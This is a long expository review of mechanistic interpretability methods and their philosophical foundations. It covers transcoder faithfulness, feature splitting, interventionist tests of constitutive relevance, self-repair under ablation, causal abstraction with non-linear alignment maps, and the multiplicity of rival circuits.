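Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in another way, because an early feature can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a two-layer network with hand-set weights that decides whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer checks each pair, and the second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer features were ever active. It had learned a lookup table that went straight from the inputs to the answer, even though breaking the connection between the layers of the real network destroys the behaviour.

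This again happens because of the penalty. Letting an already active early feature write to another layer adds little to it, while activating a new feature later adds more. The same work found signs of this in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while transcoders whose features write only to their own layer showed no such imbalance. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2 well enough to check.

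Ameisen and colleagues count short paths as an advantage of their method. In one example, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but they acknowledge that it hides a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other, and that the graph is unfaithful if the original model contains this chain.

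They also tested their graphs against the original model and found a correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it. One layer after a change, the local replacement model responded much as the original did, but the discrepancies grew rapidly over further layers. In the addition example, the change from 95 to 98 occurred in the original model, so the last-digit features do affect its answer, but the number of steps between them and the answer is much less certain.

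### Parts of the network or products of the tool?

The word "feature" can refer to something inside a model or to what it stands for. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend using the philosophers' terms "vehicle" for the internal state that carries information and "content" for the property it represents. Here, "feature" always means the vehicle. Researchers can be right about one and wrong about the other. Based on ordinary text, Ameisen and colleagues first thought that a feature for adding 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5. The direction and its effects were the same under either label, but the mistaken label put the feature in the wrong place in the calculation.

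Angius and colleagues place sparse autoencoders halfway between functional and mechanistic analysis. An autoencoder does not provide a full mechanism because it does not identify the circuitry that produces a feature. Its features are also not functions in the psychologist's sense, since in themselves they are only vectors. However, researchers can trace how one feature affects another, which brings the method closer to mechanistic analysis.

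This describes a dictionary fairly well, since a dictionary contains candidate parts without activities or organisation. It fits the addition graph less well, because that graph has parts, activities and organisation. But the graph's parts are still only candidates, and if the network does not have them, the graph describes a mechanism of the replacement model only.

Accurate copying does not show that the parts are real. Grindrod imagines printing each English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting every sheet into ten columns. Many strips would be identical, and one could rebuild many words from them, but the strips would not be units of meaning. Like Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons, they would be pieces of a real thing, cut arbitrarily.

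Grindrod is mainly interested in holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Features seem to count against this view, because the meaning of "king" might instead be built from features for "royal", "masculine" and so on. Grindrod replies that features don't look like basic ingredients in practice. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, one autoencoder had four noticeably active features, and the feature for the word "grow" itself contributed the most. Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same web of similarities as words, not at a level beneath it.

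This argument is persuasive about meaning, but it leaves open whether features are parts of a mechanism. The feature for 6 and 9 could be a working part of addition even if it isn't a basic unit of anything. A bigger problem for a mechanist is that different dictionaries give different features.

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries seemed to have even more specialised features, which is known as feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature is not active in some cases that a more specific feature covers. If a dictionary has a feature for the name "Lily", its feature for "women's names" can become one for "women's names other than Lily", so that one fewer feature is active on "Lily".

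Dictionaries can also merge properties that the network represents separately. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, imagines a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features would be enough, with two active for a blue square. A larger dictionary could have nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. It would score better on sparsity but hide that the model represents colour and shape separately. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one feature for every example in its training data.

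Grindrod cites evidence from Leask and colleagues (2025) that this problem occurs in practice. They found that small dictionaries lack some useful features that larger ones contain, while large dictionaries contain features that break down into those of smaller ones. They conclude that there is no privileged set of features, though Grindrod considers the evidence preliminary. The features also depend on training conditions. In Olah's example, repeating one input was enough to give the transcoder a new feature, even though the absolute-value network itself had not changed.

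Williams and colleagues argue that splitting is a problem only if we assume that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the real parts. This answer works well for a general "during" feature and its specialised versions, which could both be useful at different levels. It doesn't help with a feature for "women's names other than Lily", because the penalty on active features creates the exception, which need not correspond to anything in the model.

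More broadly, Smith argues against the strong feature hypothesis, the view that nearly everything a model represents has its own direction with a meaning people can understand. Smith accepts the weaker claim that many properties have such directions. But some directions may make sense only to someone who knows the model's computation, just as a variable that counts repeated steps in a program makes sense only to someone who knows the program. Other knowledge may have no direction. For example, a chess player can know how knights move without an internal statement of the rule, if many smaller habits together produce legal moves.

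Even a real feature may leave most of a network's behaviour unexplained. Smith asks how much we learn from being told that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature". The feature might respond only to the alphabet, or it might depend on grammar, which would require a very different mechanism. Even a complete dictionary of real features would therefore not fully explain the network's behaviour.

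Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. This partly solves the problem of whether an explanation's parts belong to the network, because neurons undoubtedly do. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found transcoder features far better than neurons on every measure they used, so the choice between neurons and learned features remains open. Neurons are not automatically the right parts, for the same reason that attention heads are not.

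The case for a feature therefore has to rest on what it does in the original model. There is good reason to count the feature for 6 and 9 as a part, because it is active in both sums and citations, and replacing it changes the predicted year in the expected way. A plausible label and a place in an accurate dictionary do not provide comparable support on their own.

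## What interventions on components establish

Most causal claims in interpretability depend on experiments like the one that replaced the feature for 6 and 9, and it is easy to conclude more from these experiments than they show.

The logic of interventions on components comes from James Woodward's interventionist account of causation. X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, provided the intervention does not also affect Y by a route that bypasses X. For example, if researchers test whether light keeps people awake by switching on a noisy lamp, the noise may be responsible. Millière and Buckner recommend this approach for studying language models in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. It suits neural networks well because a program can overwrite one activation without changing anything except what the network then computes from it.

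### Craver's test for parts

Many things affect a behaviour without belonging to the mechanism for it. People whose hearts have stopped can't complete a word from its first few letters, but the heart is not part of the mechanism for completing words. Philosophers use the term "constitutive relevance" for the relation that a real part has to the phenomenon and the heart lacks. In 2007 Carl Craver proposed a test for it, called mutual manipulability. A component passes if

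1. it is part of the system that shows the behaviour,
2. changing what the component does changes the behaviour, and
3. changing the behaviour changes what the component does.

The heart meets the second condition but arguably not the third, since it beats much the same whether or not someone is completing words. Blood flow in the brain meets the third condition but not the second. It increases during mental tasks, but people can still perform them if something prevents the increase, so Craver excludes it.

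Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), illustrate the experiments with a roundworm that backs away when someone taps its head. In bottom-up experiments, researchers can silence a touch-sensitive neuron and see whether the worm still retreats, or stimulate it and see whether the worm retreats without a tap. In top-down experiments, they can tap the head and record from the neuron.

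In a neural network, ablating a component is the equivalent of silencing a neuron, and patching in an activation from another prompt is the equivalent of stimulating one. In a top-down experiment, researchers would leave the components alone, give the model prompts that do and don't call for the behaviour, and record how a component's activity differs. With GPT-2 small, they could check whether the name movers attend to "Mary" when the sentence needs a name and stop when it doesn't. Researchers who plot a head's attention or collect the texts that most activate a feature do half of this, because they record activity. They also need the comparison prompts to tell whether the activity changes with the behaviour or, like the heart's, stays the same throughout.

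### Intervening on a whole

Michael Baumgartner, Alexander Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini objected that nothing could meet Craver's third condition. The worm's retreat consists of neurons firing and muscles contracting, so nobody can change the retreat without changing some of these parts. An intervention on the retreat therefore changes the parts directly rather than by way of the retreat, which Woodward's definition forbids. A whole also can't cause changes in its own parts. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out, for example, that speaking a sentence does not cause one to speak its first half.

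Craver and colleagues answer that a top-down experiment never intervenes on the whole. They treat the phenomenon as a process with a start (the tap) and an end (the retreat), and the experimenter intervenes only on the start. A component is relevant if it lies causally between the two. Their revised test requires four results:

1. When researchers start the process but prevent the component's activity, the end changes or does not occur.
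2. When they stimulate the component, the end occurs.
3. When they start the process and the end occurs, the component is active too.
4. The component's activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind, and in the same range, as in the third.

The fourth condition prevents the mistake of combining results from experiments that involve different ranges of activity. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the neuron fire faster, and overstimulating the neuron can kill it, but the brushing is too weak a stimulus to kill it.

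Interpretability researchers often break this condition. In the addition experiment, Ameisen and colleagues set features to the negative of their normal values, although these features are never negative in ordinary processing. Replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 comes closer to meeting the condition, because both features occur in ordinary processing.

Craver and colleagues say that anything that passes the test is a part, but that some parts will fail it. For example, removing one kidney may have no visible effect because the other takes over. A bicycle needs the bracket that holds its pedal spindle, but stimulating the bracket does not make the bicycle move. A model's weights are like the bracket, because every behaviour depends on them but they do not change with the prompt.

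Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that the revision gives up what made the original test interesting. The revised test finds ordinary causes between a start and an end, so constitutive explanation becomes a kind of causal explanation. It also never shows that something is not a part, because a component that fails the test may be irrelevant or may be like the kidney.

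They also argue that a component can pass the test when it shouldn't. Their example is abstract, but a version of it could occur in a language model. Suppose that on French prompts a head's output varies with the prompt, but later layers compute the answer without using it. On English prompts the later layers depend on the head's output, but that output is the same for every prompt. Researchers who record the head on French prompts and ablate or stimulate it on English ones could get all four results, even though the head never carries any information from the prompt to the answer.

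The remedy is to run every experiment in the same conditions, block the other routes, and check whether changing the start still changes the end. This is far easier in a network than in a worm, because researchers can rerun the same prompt. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the name circuit, is close to this method.

Baumgartner and Casini instead define the constituents of a phenomenon as a minimal set of its parts such that nothing can change the phenomenon without changing at least one member of the set. This definition classifies every candidate, counting both kidneys as constituents and excluding the bracket. But to apply it, researchers have to keep looking for causes that affect the phenomenon and bypass the set, and they can never be sure they have looked hard enough.

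### What is left is mediation

Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that the revised test reduces constitutive relevance to causal mediation, in which one thing affects another through something in between. Using classic experiments on the action potential, Şerban argues that scientists can meet all the test's requirements without a separate notion of constitution. Craver and colleagues had already accepted that constitutive relevance is a kind of mediation. Şerban doesn't think this undermines mechanistic research, which succeeds by skilfully investigating complicated causal structures.

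The argument matters to interpretability because causal mediation analysis is already the field's standard tool. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses the term as another name for activation patching. If Şerban is right, researchers who patch carefully already do what the philosophers' test requires, and there is no deeper relation between part and whole to find.

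This also makes the test easy to pass. Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons pass it because the signal goes through each quarter, so blocking any quarter stops the signal and stimulating one restarts it. A block of 12 transformer layers passes for the same reason. Mediation analysis can show that something lies on the route from prompt to answer, but not whether it is a sensible unit or what it does.

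### Four findings that need different evidence

Hu and colleagues distinguish several findings that researchers tend to conflate. The table applies four of them to the invented story in which Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and Ben moves them to a bag.

| Finding | Evidence for it | In the story about the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | A separate classifier can read it from the activations | The classifier can tell where Anna last saw the keys |
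| The model uses it | Changing the information changes the answer | Patching in "shelf" makes the model answer "shelf" |
| A component has a specific role | Interventions have the effects that this role predicts, and not those that rival roles predict | Changing where Anna saw the keys changes a head's output, but changing where Ben put them does not |
| The roles are organised | Interventions on several components or connections show how they depend on one another | Blocking the connection from that head to a later one removes its effect on the answer |

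The first finding, that information can be decoded from a component, is the easiest to overrate, because the network may not use that information. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it. Similarly, researchers can decode the category of an object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

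Ablation and patching can establish the second finding. To establish the third, a researcher has to say in advance what operation the component performs and what else should change, or stay the same, if that is right. (Causal abstraction, which compares interventions on a network with interventions on a simple algorithm, is a formal version of this.)

Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, activity in a motor area on each side of the brain predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each side can evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on a single side could have shown.

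### When later layers compensate

Ablating a component shows how the whole network behaves without it, which can differ greatly from what the component was contributing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found such a difference, and a large one, in a 7-billion-parameter model. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured two effects of each attention layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

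For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later one often contributed more than before, and some late MLPs that normally lower the score of the top answer lowered it less. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

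Rushing and Nanda found the same thing when they ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

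"Self-repair" suggests that the model has a backup system, but some of the effect is an accident of arithmetic. Before the unembedding step, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda give the formula for a head with no later components to respond to it:

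change in the logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

where r is the old divisor over the new one. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and r is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling alone has made up 0.19 of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average, though they stress that the figure is rough.

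The account of the name circuit needs a similar correction. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate the name movers, 39% of the repair comes from the two negative name movers rather than the backup heads, because the negative name movers lower the scores of names less than usual. Rushing and Nanda add that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, so "backup" describes only their role in this one task.

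A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a component does nothing. Induction heads may be an exception, since Rushing and Nanda report an impression that models don't seem to compensate when these heads are ablated. If so, the small effect Yin and Steinhardt found when they ablated induction heads in larger models is still evidence against the view that these heads explain how such models learn tasks from examples.

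Self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, is probably not a serious obstacle to finding circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, and because repair is usually incomplete, ablating them still has a noticeably larger effect. Misclassification is most likely for components of borderline importance, or when the test uses a narrow set of prompts on which repair happens to be complete.

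### When an ablation exaggerates

Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region involved in song immediately disrupted singing. Permanently removing the region also caused problems, but the birds recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, so its immediate effect did not measure the region's own contribution.

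Permanent changes are also hard to interpret because their effects can vary over time. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes finches in which researchers permanently muted inhibitory neurons in a song region called HVC. By the tenth day the song bore no resemblance to the original, but it later recovered. Whether the neurons seemed indispensable would therefore depend on when a researcher listened.

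Ablating a head is more like temporary silencing than permanent removal, because the other weights have no chance to adjust. Later layers receive a combination of activations that may be impossible on any real input, and they may fail for that reason alone. Rushing and Nanda recommend either not replacing the head's output with zeros, which distorts the size of the residual stream most, or holding the rescaling step fixed. Deleting the head and continuing training would be closer to permanent removal. But if the behaviour came back, the network might have learned a new way to produce it, so the result would not show how the original network worked.

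### An audit of unstated assumptions

Inferring a mechanism from a change in output depends on identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result supports a particular causal claim. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) list three for activation patching: the circuit includes every causal route, patching does not activate a route that is normally dormant, and the chosen measure captures the behaviour of interest. Self-repair can violate the first two.

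Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers to see whether they stated such assumptions. One coder classified each paper on four questions.

| Question | Results for ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | Explicitly, with its basis: 0; explicitly, without its basis: 2; implicitly: 8 |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | In their own section: 0; partly: 6; no: 4 |
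| Does the paper test whether the claim could be false? | Yes: 0; only a sensitivity analysis: 3; no: 7 |
| Does it treat a score such as faithfulness as causal support, without separately stating the assumptions? | Yes: 5; partly: 3; no: 2 |

The two papers that avoided the last problem were both critiques of other methods. Lin and Liu recommend that authors list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

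The recommendation is sensible, but the audit gives it only modest support. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and do not claim the sample is representative. In a follow-up, two coders classified 30 papers and again found none with a section on assumptions. But they saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which would rarely show whether the main text had such a section. They also agreed poorly about whether papers disclosed assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the original codes also look harsh. For example, the audit records no test that could have counted against Wang and colleagues' claim, although they tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test.

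### Which causal claims generalise

Even a well-founded causal claim may hold only for the prompts that researchers tried. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, approach this problem through the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Evidence at one level does not settle questions at the next. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the first-level question is whether some activation correlates with refusal. The second is whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. The third is whether, on a particular prompt where the model complied, a different activation would have made it refuse.

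In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claims at a higher level than the evidence supported. In a common example, researchers patch some components, find that the output changes, and call those components "the" circuit. The experiment shows that changing the components is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not that the behaviour requires them or that no other components could produce it.

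Joshi and colleagues regard third-level claims as largely unverifiable without further supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a specific activation, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with that activation changed and observe the result. Their view is more convincing for claims about concepts. To find out what a model would have done if it had represented a request as harmful, researchers first have to know which change to the activations would alter only that representation.

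Any set of experiments is consistent with several explanations, so a claim can be safely extended to new cases only if all of those explanations make the same prediction about those cases. Otherwise the claim may fail without warning. For example, after researchers edit a fact in a model, the model may give the old answer again when someone rephrases the question.

Wang and colleagues' check of the weights was useful because more ablations on the same 15 templates could not have shown whether the name circuit's name movers copy names in other kinds of sentence.

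## Whether there must be one correct explanation

Researchers usually speak of "the" circuit for a task, as if each task had only one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "the IOI circuit", which Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of choosing the right name. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit could do the task and whether it was complete, but they did not look for a very different circuit that would pass the same tests. If there is one, we need to know which of the two explains the model's behaviour, or whether both do.

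### When a network implements an algorithm

Causal abstraction is the most exact account of what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, sets of variables with rules for working out each variable from others. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm's are the quantities a person would mention when describing the steps, such as a subtotal.

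An alignment connects an algorithm to a network by giving each of the algorithm's variables its own group of activations, with no overlap between groups, and a rule for translating those activations into a value of the variable. It does not use activations outside these groups.

The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening. In symbols,

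τ(state of the network after intervention I) = state of the algorithm after intervention ω(I)

where τ translates states and ω translates interventions. If the only interventions are choices of input, this condition just requires the network and the algorithm to give the same answers, which a how-possibly explanation can do. Interventions on the intermediate steps make the condition much harder to meet.

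### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose we think the network first computes x + y, stores the subtotal at a certain location, and then adds z. To test this, we run the network on (4, 5, 6), save the activations at that location, and insert them while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues use the term "interchange intervention" for this kind of activation patching, where the hypothesis predicts the new output.

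However, an answer of 12 would not show which sum the location holds. If it held y + z instead, the answer would also be 12 (1 + 5 + 6). Saving the activations from (4, 6, 9) gives a better test.

| What the location holds | Answer with activations from (4, 5, 6) | Answer with activations from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

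Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) includes a small example with four possible inputs and two intermediate variables. Each variable is tested on all 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 tests. The network is right on all four inputs but disagrees with the algorithm in six tests, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

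In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried the addition task on a real language model, GPT-2 small. They trained it until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, then tested each row of the table at every layer. Up to layer 4, the model represented the three numbers separately. By layer 11 it represented only the total. In between, x + y was the most accurate of the three subtotals, probably because the model has access to x but not z when it processes y. But no subtotal was fully accurate at any of these layers. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the model represents different quantities for different inputs, and they propose combining several algorithms, each covering some of the inputs.

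The hypothesis that a layer already holds the total scored perfectly at every layer, even the first, where the model can't have finished the sum. The researchers exchanged 256 dimensions' worth of the residual stream, drawn from all token positions, which evidently carried everything that matters about the input. Exchanging all of that always produces the other input's answer, so the hypothesis could score perfectly without specifying any intermediate steps. Pîslar and colleagues describe a trade-off here, since an algorithm with more internal structure has more chances to be wrong. A high score is therefore good evidence for an algorithm only if it could easily have scored badly.

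### When any algorithm fits any network

Networks often spread information over many neurons, so requiring each of the algorithm's variables to match a group of neurons is usually too strict. Researchers instead apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting numbers between two inputs, and then reverse the function. The map is normally a rotation, trained to make the network match the algorithm as closely as possible.

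Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we allow any reversible function at all. They proved that every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
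3. At every layer, there are some activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network does the task correctly.

These conditions are fairly weak. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

The theorem holds because exchanging part of a layer's state between two inputs usually creates a combination that no real input would produce. An unrestricted map can send this combination to any state that is not already in use, including one that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. In the addition example, suppose we combine parts of the states for (1, 2, 3) and (4, 6, 9). To make the network appear to add x and y first, we choose a map that sends the combination to a state with the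 output 13, and to make it appear to add y and z first, we choose a map that sends it to a state with the output 16. With enough choices like this, the map itself implements the algorithm as a lookup table.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They tested a simple algorithm for choosing the right name against language models from the Pythia family. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they fail its fifth condition.

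In a second experiment, a small network was given two pairs of objects and had to judge whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither, as opposed to only one. With rotations, the obvious algorithm fitted the first two layers much better than the third, which seems to show where the network makes its comparisons. With flexible maps, the algorithm fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated where the comparisons happen. Another algorithm never scored much above 50% with any map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps, so a perfect alignment can exist but be hard to find.

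The usual reply is to restrict the maps, most often to rotations. Some evidence supports this. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the name task at around training step 3,000, and the score with rotations rose as the model improved. A large non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout, so its score didn't show what the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a justification. Some networks seem to represent certain properties non-linearly, and rotations would miss these. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so they may perform part of the computation themselves. Sutter and colleagues use the term "non-linear representation dilemma" for the choice between simple maps, which may miss real structure, and flexible ones, which may fit structure that the network doesn't have.

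The dilemma looks less serious if we judge a map by how well it generalises. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear maps on names absent from training, the scores were low, as we should expect from a lookup table with no entries for new names. We could therefore require an alignment to work on new kinds of input, and to score much better on the trained network than the same sort of map does on a random one. Neither requirement assumes that representations are linear. Together they would exclude the alignments with random networks, although several alignments with the trained network might still pass.

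### Counting the rivals in a tiny network

To find out how many explanations can pass, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for an almost exhaustive search. One of them has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. For example:

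(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Méloux and colleagues searched a network for explanations in the two ways interpretability researchers normally do. They first looked for circuits to interpret, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found matches for both algorithms, with 159 perfect alignments in total.

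Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more logical operations at once, up to about four, reduced these numbers, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

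These totals exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit still counts as perfect if we add a connection that makes no difference, so many of the 85 may be variations on one another. Many interpretations may also conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is true, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are. If we treat every activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "or". If we set the threshold at 1.5, it computes "and". Both descriptions fit because the neuron counts the true inputs. Méloux and colleagues allow only true-or-false variables, so their search can't return the counting description, which would reconcile the two.

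They acknowledge the limits of such small examples but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should explain why. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers took up the question for language models in 2026. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched one model for circuits with as little in common as possible. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task the same and varied how common the words in the prompt were. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) examined how conclusions about circuits change with the method of comparison. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tried to detect whether two models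 use the same algorithm without first identifying it.

| Work | Models | Main task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-2 | Choosing the right name | Two circuits with 4.1% overlap, both 100% accurate |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Five Pythia models, 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters | Copying a repeated sequence | Different connections, but a shared core with at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model |
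| Sheng and Fu | Dense and sparse transformers, about 416 million parameters | Predicting the next step of a proof | Low overlap in connections; high overlap in heads, until ties are broken at random |
| Sun and Toneva | GPT-2 and Pythia models | Choosing the right name | Similarity score of 0.13 between families, 0.73 and 0.92 within them |

The figures are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues measure overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Their two circuits contain 1,158 and 1,289 of about 32,500 connections, and share 96. The researchers describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of the same sizes would share only about 46. On eight other tasks, the overlap between pairs of circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11%.

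When Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times for the name task, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Those 11 connections alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time, which suggests that the circuits share a very small core, although Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence against one.

Other methods of finding circuits gave unstable results too. One widely used method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters. Changing the order in which it tests the heads within a layer should not matter, but it produced noticeably different circuits. The results also depended on how the behaviour was defined. When a method called Edge Pruning only had to find circuits that chose the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible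 next token, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. Méloux and colleagues' finding about training on several operations also suggests that the more a circuit has to explain, the fewer alternatives there are.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for copying tasks such as continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They drew the tokens from four bands based on frequency in the training data, and added a mixed set for comparison. The circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger, but the connections found only for one band also helped with the others, and swapping internal activations between bands did no harm. Comparing only the lists of connections could therefore make the models appear to copy rare and common tokens differently, an apparent difference that Bayat Makou and colleagues call "phantom specialization".

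To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. These circuits differed both in what they did and in which connections they contained. This gives some reason to trust the negative result, though the tests could have missed very small effects and did not look at individual features or token positions.

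Their results depended heavily on which connections they kept when they tested a circuit. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, including connections outside the circuit. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the circuit's own connections. A circuit can therefore look faithful because of connections that the researcher never claimed were part of it.

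Sheng and Fu found a similar problem with comparisons between models. They trained transformers to predict steps in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and compared ordinary models with sparse ones, in which most weights are zero. The lists of the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each model overlapped a great deal. But many heads had equal scores, and a fixed tie-breaking rule will pick the same heads in both models even if neither model uses them more than others. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

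A different finding held up better. Some components appeared in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not in the circuits for the individual rules. When Sheng and Fu ablated these components in the sparse model, accuracy fell on the combined proofs but stayed mostly the same on the single-rule ones. The ablation gives evidence about what the components do, which no measure of overlap can provide.

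### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva avoid comparing lists of components. They start from the idea that two models share an algorithm if every network that implements one model's algorithm also implements the other's. To approximate this, they make altered copies of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm the same. They then check whether each model's internal representations are closer to those of its own altered copy or to those of the other model. Their score is

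congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds, each round makes two comparisons, and s counts how often the altered copy is at least as close as the other model. If the copies are always closer, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If the other model is closer half the time, s/n is 1 and the score is 1, because representations alone can't tell the two models apart.

They first tried the method on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count duplicates. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The score seems to reflect how closely two algorithms are related.

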